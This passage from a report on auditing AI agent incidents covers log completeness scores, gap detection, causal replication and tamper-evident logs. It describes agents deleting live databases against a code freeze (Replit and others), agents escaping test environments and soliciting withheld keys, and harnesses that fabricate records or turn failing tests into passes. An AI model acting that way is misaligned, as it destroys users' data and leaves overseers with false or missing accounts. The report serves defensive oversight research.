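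For links, Nian and colleagues define Attribution Completeness as the share of actions that investigators can trace from the component that carried them out back to the person or organization that started the task. This is narrower than the share of causal links because it covers authority but not the agent's reasons. For questions, they use the share of an organization's machine-checkable rules for which the record shows whether the agent complied. If a rule requires approval before a certain tool runs and the log has no field for approvals, nobody can check that rule, however many events the log contains. Nian and colleagues have not measured all of this on one deployed system, and they leave the passing thresholds to each organization.

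Agents' own reports cover a very small share of events. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared reports with logs in 5,115 sessions and found that the average report referred to 9.4 percent of the actions in its session. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. These omissions don't make the reports bad summaries, since a summary has to leave out most actions, but a company that kept only the reports would have no record of most events.

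### Solozobov's completeness score

The Decision Evidence Maturity Model, the source of the turnaround bands for answering an outsider's question, also offers a formula for completeness. Solozobov designed it to counter what the model calls the "container fallacy", the assumption that an organization with a log must have enough evidence. The model defines sufficiency as a relation:

S ⊆ Q × P × 2^E

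Q is the set of questions an outsider is entitled to ask, P is the set of properties of a decision, and E is the set of kinds of evidence, so 2^E is the set of all possible combinations of those kinds. S contains every triple of a question, a property and a combination of evidence in which the evidence is enough to establish the property for that question. For example, a log might be enough to establish which command an agent ran but not who permitted it.

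Solozobov's software sorts each property into one of these categories and gives it a weight:

- **Fully fillable (1):** the evidence establishes the property.
- **Partially fillable (0 to 1):** some evidence is missing or incomplete. The weight is the software's confidence, which is 0.5 by default.
- **Structurally unfillable (0):** the record contains no evidence of the required kind.
- **Opaque (1):** outsiders cannot inspect the property, as with a model's internal reasoning.
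- **Conflicting (no weight yet):** sources disagree. Solozobov has defined this category but not yet implemented a way to score it.

The model starts from eight properties, but the software merges the agent's identity with the authority behind it, which leaves seven. Completeness is the sum of their weights divided by seven:

completeness = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₇) / 7

Solozobov ran the software on 140 synthetic scenarios: 20 for each of six arrangements of agents, and 20 for a conventional rule-based system without an agent. The "one system" column covers runs that took place entirely in an environment that produces structured records, and the other column covers runs that crossed into other systems, such as external tool servers or websites.

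| Arrangement | One system | Across systems |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.0% | 71.1% |
| Several agents | 67.5% | 53.6% |
| Agent with human approval | 94.3% | 79.3% |
| No agent | 100.0% | Not tested |

The order is plausible because a recorded approval helps to establish who authorized an action, while delegation among agents makes this harder to trace. But the scenarios cannot confirm the order, because Solozobov wrote both the scenarios and the rules for scoring them, and acknowledges that the expected pattern is built into both. In one system, all 20 scenarios for an agent with human approval received the same score, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 94.3 to 94.3, whereas real incidents would vary more.

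### Where the 57.1 percent comes from

Solozobov also scored three real incidents from public reports. One is the Replit deletion. Another is an anonymous forum report from August 2025 that a Cursor agent had run a command to delete a user's home directory. In the third, from February 2026, a Claude Code session destroyed the infrastructure of the course platform DataTalks.Club, including two and a half years of student submissions, which the operator later restored from backups. All three scored 57.1 percent, with the same category for every property:

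| Property | What it covers | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What the agent received | Partially fillable | 0.5 |
| Policy basis | The rule that permitted the action | Structurally unfillable | 0 |
| Identity and authority | Who acted, and for whom | Fully fillable | 1 |
| Action boundary | The permissions and settings in force | Structurally unfillable | 0 |
| Reasoning | Why the agent chose the action | Opaque | 1 |
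| Output action | What the agent did | Fully fillable | 1 |
| Resulting state | The condition of the system afterwards | Partially fillable | 0.5 |

The weights add up to 4 out of 7, or 57.1 percent. The reasoning, which nobody has established, contributes 1 of those 4. If this opaque property counted as zero, the score would be 3/7, or 42.9 percent.

Solozobov argues for full weight on the grounds that trying to reconstruct a model's internal reasoning confuses governance with explainability, and that auditors can instead examine the "authorisation envelope": the inputs available to the agent, the constraints on it and the actions open to it. They can then judge whether the agent stayed within its permissions without knowing its reasons. That is a sensible way to judge compliance, but it doesn't work well for these three incidents because the public record lacks the policy and permissions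 that make up much of the envelope. It is also the wrong rule for a causal chain, because the agent's reason for acting is one of the links.

Solozobov has not been consistent about this weight. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), a pilot from May, gave opaque properties a weight of zero. Solozobov's *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026), from July, counts opaque evidence as absent but flags it separately. The proposal here is to treat opaque evidence in agent incidents the same way. This would lower every score on the synthetic scenarios by 14.3 points, because the reasoning in them is always opaque. The score for the scenario with several agents across systems would drop from 53.6 to 39.3 percent, and the score for the system without an agent would drop to 85.7 percent.

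The weight given to partial evidence matters just as much. Solozobov chose 0.5 as a default and has not calibrated it against independent cases. With two partially fillable properties, the score for the three incidents could range, depending on that weight, from 42.9 to 71.4 percent if the reasoning counts in full, and from 28.6 to 57.1 percent if it counts as zero. Because the same evidence can produce such different scores, comparisons between organizations would be meaningless unless they used identical weights.

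An average can also hide a critical gap. Solozobov's main question about the three incidents was under what rules anyone had authorized the destructive action. The two properties most relevant to that question, the policy basis and the action boundary, both scored zero, so it can't be answered even though the reconstruction is rated more than half complete. The July paper instead defines the headline score as the lowest score among the properties a claim depends on. Under that rule, an account that needs the policy basis would score zero. The software released with the paper doesn't calculate this minimum yet and uses something close to an average.

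The identical results suggest that the categories are coarse. An anonymous forum post received the same score as the Replit case, in which the chief executive had confirmed the deletion. Solozobov also counts Replit's output action as fully established, although what the command did to the data remains unclear. Of the six links in the Replit chain, public evidence arguably establishes four: the standing instruction, the shared database, the credentials and the loss. Link completeness would then be 67 percent, but the missing links include the command itself.

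No second person has checked the categories that the software assigned to the scenarios or the incidents. Solozobov presents the results as a demonstration that the method can run, and they should not be read as estimates of how complete reconstructions usually are. The list of properties is more useful than the percentage because an organization can use it to decide what kind of record to add. The May pilot applied the same properties to worked examples from six vendors' tracing formats. All of them had a gap in the record of the agent's reasoning, while the availability of evidence for the policy basis, the permissions and the operator's identity depended on the format.

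### Finding gaps by numbering the entries

Scoring completeness requires knowing how many events occurred, which a log alone cannot establish. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that even a log that passes every integrity check may omit events. One way to expose omissions is to number the entries. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for multi-agent systems that does this at five points: when an agent calls a model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. The recorders at these points are programs the agents cannot control, and each numbers its entries in a separate sequence for every channel it watches.

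If entry 43 follows entry 41 on the tool channel, investigators know that one entry is missing, even if they cannot tell what it contained. They can raise an alarm as soon as entry 43 arrives. An omission at the end of a log is harder to notice because no later entry reveals the gap.

The resulting guarantee covers only the channels with recorders. If an agent finds a password and uses it to reach a database through an unwatched connection, the tool log will have no gap, because no recorder numbered that action. Sardianos and colleagues therefore want the operator to list the watched channels, and any known unwatched ones, in a sealed document before the system starts. An investigator could then distinguish evidence that has disappeared from evidence that the operator never planned to collect.

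They also limit what investigators can conclude from a complete log. With a sealed, numbered record from one recorder, investigators can describe what that recorder captured. To make a claim about cause, they also need to replay the incident with parts removed, and to name a responsible party, they need independent recorders in different organizations.

HANSARD includes another number, the synergy residual, which could be mistaken for a measure of missing evidence. It compares the harm that investigators could prevent by removing all the agents with the harm they could prevent by removing agents one at a time:

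ρ = (v(all agents) − sum of v(each agent alone)) / v(all agents)

Here v is how much the probability of harm falls when investigators replay the incident without the agents in question. Suppose two agents each had orders to delete the same database, and either would have done it if the other had not. The deletion still happens if only one agent is removed, so v is 0 for each agent. Removing both prevents it, so v is 1 for the pair, and the residual is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. If the deletion had instead required both agents to act in turn, removing either would have prevented it. Then v would be 1 for each agent and 1 for the pair, and the residual would be (1 − 2)/1 = −1.

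A high residual means the harm came from the combination of agents. Sardianos and colleagues also expect influence through hidden channels to raise the residual, but the two redundant agents would produce a residual of 1 even with perfect records. The residual therefore doesn't measure how much of the chain remains unexplained. Nobody has calibrated it, and HANSARD is a design that its creators have not yet built or tested.

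Where entries have no numbers, an organization can compare the log with a list of events that should have occurred. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, defines coverage as

C = M / N

where N is the number of mandatory events expected and M is the number of those with at least one validated record. The expected number has to come from somewhere other than the log. For example, a company might require a recorded approval for every refund its agent makes. If the payment provider lists 40 refunds and the log contains approvals for 34, coverage is 85 percent. If the company took the number of refunds from its own log and the other six were missing entirely, it would calculate 34 out of 34 and report 100 percent. Brömme cautions that even a genuine 100 percent covers only the expected events, and an agent's most damaging action may be one that nobody expected.

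### Estimating what is missing

Investigators can estimate what share of an agent's actions a log contains even if nobody knows how many actions the agent took. The simplest way is to draw a random sample from one source and look for each item in another. Suppose a database's own log lists thousands of changes made under the agent's credentials, and investigators draw 100 at random and find matching tool calls in the transcript for 92 of them. The transcript then contains an estimated 92 percent of the changes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 85 to 96 percent.

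To find changes that the transcript lacks, an investigator has to sample changes from the database and look for them in the transcript. Sampling tool calls from the transcript and looking for them in the database would show only whether the recorded calls took effect. The sample also covers only what its source can record, so a database log gives no information about emails the agent sent.

A transcript can be missing changes even when a sample finds none missing. If investigators sample 100 changes and find all of them in the transcript, they can be 95 percent confident only that no more than about 3 percent of all changes are missing. Out of 10,000 changes, that could be as many as 300, and one of them might be the deletion they are trying to explain. Sampling is useful for judging a log's general quality, but investigators should check every event close to the harm.

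Capture-recapture goes further and estimates the actions that neither source recorded. Biologists use it to count animals: they catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. For agents, the two catches are two logs. If the first contains n₁ actions, the second n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the harness logged 180 actions, a network gateway logged 150, and 135 are in both logs. The gateway logged 135 of the harness's 180 actions, or 75 percent, so it probably logged 75 percent of all actions. If its 150 actions are 75 percent of the total, the estimated total is 150 / 0.75 = 200. The two logs together contain 180 + 150 − 135 = 195 different actions, so about 5 are missing from both.

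This estimate works only if the logs miss actions independently. If an outage had stopped both logs while the agent took another 50 actions, the true total would be 250, but the estimate would still be 200 because none of the three numbers in the formula would change. Investigators would believe that 5 actions were missing when 55 were. If the logs tend to miss different actions, their overlap is smaller and the estimate is too high.

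*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method on agents. The main experiment replayed recorded agent sessions through two separate routes, with 316 to 353 actions per run, while an independent ledger kept the true count. During each run, Theodoro shut down the two relays that carried the logs and later restarted them. On average, 6.8 percent of a run's actions appeared in no log.

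Two of the records were ordinary activity logs, and both lost entries in the same outage. The third was the system's final state, such as the files and database entries that remained after the run. It survived the outage but could not show changes the agent had later overwritten or undone. Theodoro combined the two activity logs into one list and compared it with the final state.

The 95 percent interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, and the typical error was about 4 actions. Theodoro planned 300 runs but excluded 23 for technical faults, apparently mostly because the laptop running the experiment had gone to sleep or was low on battery. If those runs count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, and it is uncertain whether the method met its 90 percent target.

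When the method used only the two activity logs, without the final state, its estimated range contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs, and its estimates were on average 54 actions too low. The two logs had missed the same actions, as in the example of the shared outage.

Theodoro tested the estimate on recorded agent sessions from which a program had removed log entries, and found other ways it can fail. When identifiers were exact and entries were lost one at a time, the interval contained the true count in about 95 percent of trials.

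| What went wrong | Trials in which the interval held the true count |
|---|---|
| Matching entries by what the action did, without an exact identifier | 89% in one environment, 40% in another |
| Logging a script of many actions as a single call | 76% |
| Losing 12 consecutive actions together | 56% |
| Losing all of a script's entries together | 47% |
| Losing a fifth more of the actions that the final state could not show | 19% |

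An organization could not reliably detect these failures from the estimates alone. In the last case, the interval was usually wrong but barely wider than normal. An organization therefore has to judge from the design of its system whether the method applies. It needs to know every route by which an agent can act, whether at least two logs list the individual actions on each route, and which logs could fail together. At least one record should also be of a different kind, such as the final state of a database.

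Counting gaps in numbered entries is simpler and often better, but it misses actions that were never numbered. In another simulation, 5 percent of actions bypassed the gateway that numbered them. The interval from counting gaps then contained the true count in only 0.2 percent of trials, compared with 93 percent for an estimate from three logs. An organization with both numbered entries and a separate record of the final state could use each to check the other.

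Theodoro's main experiment used one test system, and no agent in it was trying to hide its actions. An agent that deliberately deleted the same entries from every log would violate the independence assumption. Even a correct estimate gives only the number of missing actions, and one missing deletion could change the causal chain while five missing searches might not matter to an investigation.

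## How can the stated cause be tested?

A complete log shows the order of events, but not which of them caused the incident. Suppose a transcript shows that an agent read a customer's angry email and ran a clean-up script, and that a database table then disappeared. The email may have had nothing to do with the loss. The script may be harmless on every other database the company owns. Given the same input again, the agent might stop to ask a question.

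To test a stated cause, investigators ask whether the harm would have happened without it. Because an agent's choices vary, they compare how likely the harm is with the condition in place and without it. Several conditions can pass this "but-for" test at once. On the usual account of the Replit deletion, the records would have survived if the agent had lacked write access to live data, if development had used a separate database, or if the agent had not run the command. Which of these is called "the cause" usually depends on who is in a position to fix it.

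The test fails when causes are redundant. If two agents have orders to delete the same database and one does it, removing that agent doesn't change the outcome, because the other would delete it instead. Sardianos and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents, which they call "attribution laundering".

Sardianos and colleagues address this with a definition of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Investigators hold some of the other events as they happened, remove the suspected cause, and replay the incident. The other agent did nothing in the real incident, so they keep it inactive when they remove the agent that acted. The database then survives, so the agent that acted counts as a cause. Investigators may hold an event only at the value it really had, which keeps them from inventing convenient circumstances. They cannot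 try every combination of events, so the researchers would have them declare a limit on the search and report an empty result as "no cause found" within that limit, never as proof that the suspect was not a cause.

### Rebuilding an incident without its cause

Wang and colleagues use a system called ROGUE-AI to apply the but-for test to public reports. The system treats a report as a causal claim with five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard in that environment, an action by the agent, and the resulting harm. In the Replit case, the task is to fix a bug in a demo app, and the environment is a code repository under a freeze. The hazard is a test suite that shares the live database, the action is running the tests, and the harm is the loss of the records.

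AI agents then build two offline versions of the incident. The incident condition contains the hazard. The matched control keeps everything else, including whatever made the action attractive, and removes only the hazard. Models attempt the task several times in each version, and ordinary code inspects the files or database afterwards to decide whether harm occurred. The effect of the hazard on a given model is

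τ = Pr(harm | do(hazard)) − Pr(harm | do(no hazard))

where "do" means that the experimenters set the condition themselves instead of waiting to observe it. The report's claim holds for that model if τ is above zero. A replication also has to meet five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | How ROGUE-AI checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some behaviour leads to the harm in the incident condition | A script that acts recklessly causes the harm |
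| Harm needs the hazard | No behaviour leads to the harm in the control | The same script runs there without harm |
| Minimal difference | The two versions differ only in the hazard | Code compares their files, tools and prompts |
| Natural path | Ordinary work on the task reaches the hazard, with no more pressure than the report describes | A model from another vendor walks through the task |
| Fidelity to the report | Every element comes from the report or a primary source, and neutral defaults fill the gaps | A card ties each element to a sentence in the report |

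A replication that fails on natural path or fidelity can still correctly measure the effect of its own hazard, but that hazard may differ from the one in the report.

Wang and colleagues compare the two versions with a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a result this lopsided if the hazard made no difference. Five models with three runs each give 15 sessions per version. If 5 incident sessions and no control sessions end in harm, the probability that all five would fall on the incident side by chance is 3,003/142,506, or about 2 percent. To pass, the probability must be below 5 percent after a correction for running many tests, some of which would pass by chance. One model's three runs per version can never meet that threshold, because even 3 out of 3 against 0 out of 3 has a probability of 5 percent. A replication that passes is "supported", and one with some harm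 but too little to pass is "suggestive".

Checking an incident report against primary sources before testing its stated cause can keep an investigator from testing something that never happened. Of the 253 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, 76 had records that needed a correction against a primary source, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Another 2 conflicted with their sources, and 7 remained unconfirmed.

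From the rest, the system built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of incident sessions, depending on the model, and in at most 1 percent of control sessions. Wang and colleagues also give a headline figure of 89 percent of replications reproduced, which combines results of very different strength:

| Result | Replications |
|---|---|
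| Supported in the main runs | 32 |
| Suggestive in the main runs | 23 |
| Harm, but no finished control session | 2 |
| Harm only with older or weaker models | 23 |
| Harm only in later rounds, after changes to the replication | 16 |
| Never reproduced | 12 |

The 89 percent covers every row except the last, and a single harmful session was enough to count. Changes in later rounds included giving the agent more turns and adding product details that the original report had left out. The 32 supported replications are the better figure for judging whether a named cause is real, although 5 of them had no control that differed from the incident condition only in the hazard.

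The outcome also depends on who builds the replication. Another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the originals, and the two versions agreed in only 6 cases on whether the incident repeated. Chance probably explains some of the disagreement, since each version had only about three runs.

### What the Replit replication shows

In the rebuilt Replit incident, a user reports that the search for executives is broken. The system prompt declares a code freeze, and the project's README lists one database for preview, testing and the live app. The test setup recreates the table of executives, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

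The models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions, while all 15 control sessions kept them. This is good evidence that a shared database can turn a routine check into a deletion. But the result varied widely between models. GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 60 repeated sessions, which puts its true rate of harm below about 6 percent. When Wang and colleagues ran the incident in two commercial coding products, one with GPT-5.6-sol and the other with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both models asked for permission because of the freeze.

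Replit's own model from July 2025 was not among the five. Differences between models explained only 2 percent of the variation in harm rates, while differences between replications explained 75 percent. Using a substitute is therefore often reasonable, but the Replit incident seems to be an exception.

The replication also doesn't explain the original event. Its test suite is only a stand-in for whatever removed the records. Because the freeze order is always in the system prompt, the replication cannot show whether the order had dropped out of the original model's input. Wang and colleagues have shown that a shared database could produce such a loss, but Replit's logs would be needed to establish that it did so on 18 July 2025.

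A failed replication is not conclusive either. EchoLeak involved a real flaw, which Microsoft had fixed, but the incident never reproduced because the model treated the injected requests as attacks and refused them. It was one of 12 incidents that never reproduced, and for most of these the report left out what had led the agent to the harmful step.

Replication can test one step in a causal chain even when the other steps cannot be reproduced. Wang and colleagues could not rebuild the vulnerabilities that let agents out of their test environment in the Hugging Face intrusion, but they could test how agents had begun to coordinate. They gave 70 agents separate tasks and withheld a necessary key from half of them. When a line in a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for one. When that line listed a read-only mirror instead, none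 of the 70 agents posted anything.

### Changing one thing at the harmful step

To find out why a model took a harmful step, Wang and colleagues cut off 208 harmful sessions just before that step and had the same model choose its next step again. It chose five times with the input unchanged and five times under each of several edits, such as removing the task's request for the step or adding a warning about the hazard. They counted an edit as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not. The neutral note matters because any extra text might change what a model does.

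At least one edit passed in 118 of the 208 sessions, and two or more passed in 62, so harmful steps often had several causes. Removing the task's request or its pressure worked in 63 sessions. In 53, a warning about the hazard worked wherever it appeared, which suggests the model had not recognized the danger. In another 42, the model could see the hazard and kept choosing the harmful step under every edit. In another 14, the model seldom or never repeated the harmful step.

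The criteria also required that the 95 percent confidence intervals for the edited and unedited versions not overlap. With five repeats of each version, that happens only if all five unedited repeats cause harm and none of the edited ones do, so the criteria would have excluded weaker causes.

Replit could run a similar test on its agent's deletion of records if it kept the model's exact input and could still run the model. Its engineers could restore the freeze order just before the command, state that the order covers database commands, or label the database as live. If one of these edits stopped the deletion, that would favor the corresponding explanation. If the model still deleted the records in all three cases, it would probably have done so even with all of this information.

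### Asking a model to find the faulty step

Rerunning an incident takes time and access. Automated failure attribution needs less of both: a language model reads the transcript of a failed run and identifies the agent and step responsible. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, made this a standard task. It contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, each labeled with its decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Models did badly at first. *AgenTracer*, which introduces a model trained for the task, reports that the accuracy of leading reasoning models is generally below 10 percent.

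Newer methods give the model more structure. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the model map which steps used the results of earlier ones, trace suspicious steps forward to the failure, and only then choose one as the cause. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) argue in *BLADE* that knowing where information came from does not show where it went wrong. In one of their examples, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong answer spread to later steps. BLADE therefore also checks whether each agent correctly used what it received.

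| Method | Failed runs | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, natural failures | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built systems | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Who&When, automatically built systems | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, injected errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | Who&When Pro, injected errors, three systems | 59.2–84.0% | 56.6–80.9% |

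The two methods used different underlying models, so the rows can't be used to rank them. The rows do show that injected errors are mostly easier to find than natural ones. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset includes only injected errors that turned success into failure, which gives its labels a causal basis that labels based on a reader's judgment lack.

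Injected errors can look artificial, however. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step alone, without comparing it with the rest of the run. In the two Who&When Pro systems that record reasoning, it found the faulty step in 95 and 100 percent of runs. In one of them, a text-game agent, the reasoning stopped after the injected error, so picking the last step with reasoning was right 99.7 percent of the time. Models without special training did not follow that cue, but models trained on the benchmark's labels came to depend on it. A high score on injected errors is therefore weak evidence that a method can trace causes in a real incident, and results on natural failures are a better guide.

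Human readers can be quite consistent. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labeled each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for customer-service tasks and 0.67 for longer programming tasks. However, readers who agree on a step can all be wrong about its effect.

### Restarting from saved states

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested such labels by experiment. They took 47 failed attempts at fixing software bugs, restored the agent's environment at many points in each run, and let the agent continue from there again and again. The share of continuations that succeed estimates V(hₜ), the probability of success given everything up to step t. The loss at a step is then

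Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

In one run, a file search at step 6 turned the agent towards the wrong part of the program, though nothing had visibly gone wrong yet. Of 32 continuations started before that step, 9 succeeded, while none started after it did. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop in success rate came at or before the agent's first change to the code.

Four AI judges read the same transcripts. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step where the probability of success fell most, and the probability did not fall at 66 percent of the steps they blamed. A human annotator did only somewhat better, with no fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested. Readers tend to notice the point where an agent states a wrong idea in full or acts on it, which may be well after the agent adopted it. The two newest judges also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

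Restarting does not always identify a single decisive step either. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chance of success fell gradually over many steps. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure, it picked the exact step with the largest loss only 28 percent of the time. They had more success with the "point of no return", after which the chance of success is almost certainly below 15 percent. An incident report could similarly state when the harm became nearly unavoidable, without naming one fatal mistake.

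These were failed repairs. For a deletion, the method would need to track the probability of harm instead of success. The investigator already knows which command did the damage, but a sudden rise in that probability long before the command would show where to look for the reason.

Restarting also requires preparation. Shen and colleagues could restore 74 percent of the runs they tried. The others produced values that differed each time, so the restored state did not match the record. Each curve took an average of 331 continuations. For agents in general, Sardianos and colleagues propose saving the random seed, the sampling settings, the exact model version and every tool response, so that a replay never touches a real system. But if the replayed agent makes a call that the original never made, there is no saved response to return. A saved copy of the whole environment avoids this problem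 for calls to anything inside the copy.

The hardest requirement to meet is access to the original model. Shen and colleagues used models with downloadable weights, which they could run for as long as they liked. With a commercial model, an outsider needs the provider to keep the same version available and to allow the tests. In the Hugging Face case, the outside investigators had transcripts but no access to the model. Tests on a substitute model can show whether an environment is dangerous, but they reveal little about why the original model acted as it did.

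### Recorded reasoning as evidence of motive

When investigators don't have access to the model, the best evidence of why the agent acted is often the reasoning recorded before the action. This reasoning is more useful than an explanation the agent gives afterward, but it does not always match what caused the action.

Sardianos and colleagues cite work suggesting that an agent's written reasoning becomes less informative when developers train the model against a monitor that reads it. In their design, an investigator records this reasoning as the agent's output but may not infer a causal link from it.

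The agent's text can also omit the hazard. Wang and colleagues had a model review 164 harmful sessions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had received a tool output that showed the hazard, such as a list of files with zero bytes. The agent's own text did not name the hazard before the harm in any of the 164 sessions. In 15 sessions, the agent quoted the evidence but did not treat it as a risk. An investigator who relied on the text alone could not tell whether the agent had missed the hazard or disregarded it.

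Investigators still use recorded reasoning because they find much less without it. When Xu and Gao removed the reasoning from the text-game transcripts, the accuracy of three AI judges fell from 56–59 percent to 11–15 percent. The effect is probably smaller in real incidents, since the errors injected into those transcripts were often visible in the reasoning.

A stated reason is best treated as a hypothesis. According to its output, the Replit agent ran the command because the database "appeared empty". An engineer with the saved input and the original model could edit the earlier query result so that it plainly listed the records, then rerun the step. If the agent then left the database alone, that would support the stated motive. If it ran the command anyway, the stated motive would be wrong or incomplete.

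## How can an outsider check the account?

If Replit's engineers reran the deletion and published the result, a customer would still have to trust that the saved input was genuine and that the log was complete. Cryptography can largely settle whether anyone changed a record after the harness wrote it, but showing that the record was complete to begin with requires a second record from someone else.

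### Sealing a four-entry log

When an agent's log is a hash chain, the logging software computes each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous hash.

| Entry | Text | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request to remove duplicate accounts | h₁ = H(entry 1) |
| 2 | Search of the account table | h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁) |
| 3 | Deletion of 40 accounts | h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂) |
| 4 | Report that the duplicates are gone | h₄ = H(entry 4, h₃) |

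If someone later changes "40 accounts" to "4 accounts", entry 3 produces a different h₃, and h₄ no longer matches. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute both hashes. Anyone who controls the log can do that quickly, so the chain protects an outsider only if the outsider already holds a copy of h₄.

The organization digitally signs h₄ with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it. Others can't forge the signature without the private key, but the organization can rewrite its log and sign again.

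A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. If a₁ to a₄ are the hashes of the four entries taken separately, then

root = H(H(a₁, a₂), H(a₃, a₄))

To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the organization gives the outsider the entry, a₄ and H(a₁, a₂). The outsider computes the remaining hashes and compares the final one with the root, without reading the other three entries. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes.

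External anchoring means sending the root to someone outside the organization before any dispute arises. If the organization rewrites its log afterwards, the new root won't match the old one. Changes made before anchoring leave no trace, so frequent anchoring gives a forger less time to make them.

Suppose the harness never writes entry 3. The software chains, signs and anchors the remaining three entries, and every check passes. The log shows only that the agent searched a table and filed a report.

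| What happens to entry 3 | Chain and signature | Anchored root | Separate log of database changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger edits it later | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The organization edits it later and signs again | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The harness never writes it | Missed | Missed | Detected |

Numbering the entries, as HANSARD does, would reveal the gap only if a recorder outside the harness assigned the numbers.

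### Why an organization's own log cannot clear it

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, from October 2026, proves this limit. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent to outsiders. In one history, the agent sent two emails, both with approval. In another, it also sent a third without approval, and the log omits it. The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first, so a rule that never errs must return "undecidable". Signatures don't help, because they cover the same entries in both cases.

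A claim that the agent sent no email without approval is easier to disprove than to support. One authenticated email without an approval disproves it, provided the record of approvals is complete and the firm's agent team can't alter it. To support the claim, an auditor needs an independent record that would have shown any violation, such as the log of a gateway that every outgoing email must pass through.

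The proof assumes that independent records are accurate, but even an accurate record may not show who acted. In the paper's constructed example, the agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. A person may have used the same account, so the gateway record shows that a fourth email was sent, but not that the agent sent it.

### Testing a log against a harness that lies

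In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record that aider, a coding harness, keeps of its own runs, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's check because aider had computed the hashes from the false text.

The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness. It recorded every message between harness and model, every process the harness started and every file it changed. A script then compared the ledger with aider's record, treating anything only in the ledger as an omission and anything only in the record as a fabrication. The script found all 28.

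That was the easiest test, since the researchers knew what was false. In a harder one, they fixed the comparison rules in advance and collected new runs with another vendor's model. The script found 64 of 66 altered records and reported no fabrications in 84 clean ones. On an earlier set in five formats, it found 109 of 115 altered records but also flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals. The researchers then added exemptions, which reduced the false alarms to one.

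The ledger also exposed a real fault in SWE-agent, a widely used research harness. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in the saved records showed that anything was missing. An investigator reading those records would not know what the model had first tried to do.

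Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second log. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, one AI reader flagged 49 percent of the altered copies and 5 percent of the originals. Another caught 85 percent of the altered copies but also flagged 42 percent of the originals. Human volunteers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37 percent of the altered copies and 10 percent of the originals.

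A harness can also give the model false information. In 14 runs, the researchers rewrote any failing test results as passes before either the model or the record received them. The log of model traffic contained the same false results. The process log revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test failed, because it had stored the test program's exit code. An outside log therefore needs to cover the agent's actions as well as its messages.

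These experiments used five harnesses and tasks that lasted at most seven minutes. Dai and colleagues also examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine chaining, Merkle trees and anchoring in one prototype. Each entry has eight fields:

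- the action the model proposed
- the verdict of any guardrail
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- its effects
- the sources the agent had used
- the versions of the code
- the agent that delegated the task

The researchers left the model's reasoning out of the log, partly for privacy and partly because providers may forbid recording it. The recorder can therefore show what an agent did and who approved it, but little about why. It also doesn't guarantee that every action reaches the log.

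One experiment compared five versions, each adding one layer, by tampering with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. A fork is a second, conflicting copy of the log.

| Version | Edits and deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With structured fields | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a hash chain | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With a Merkle tree | 100% | 100% | 0% |
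| With roots on a blockchain | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last entry, which has no successor to expose them.

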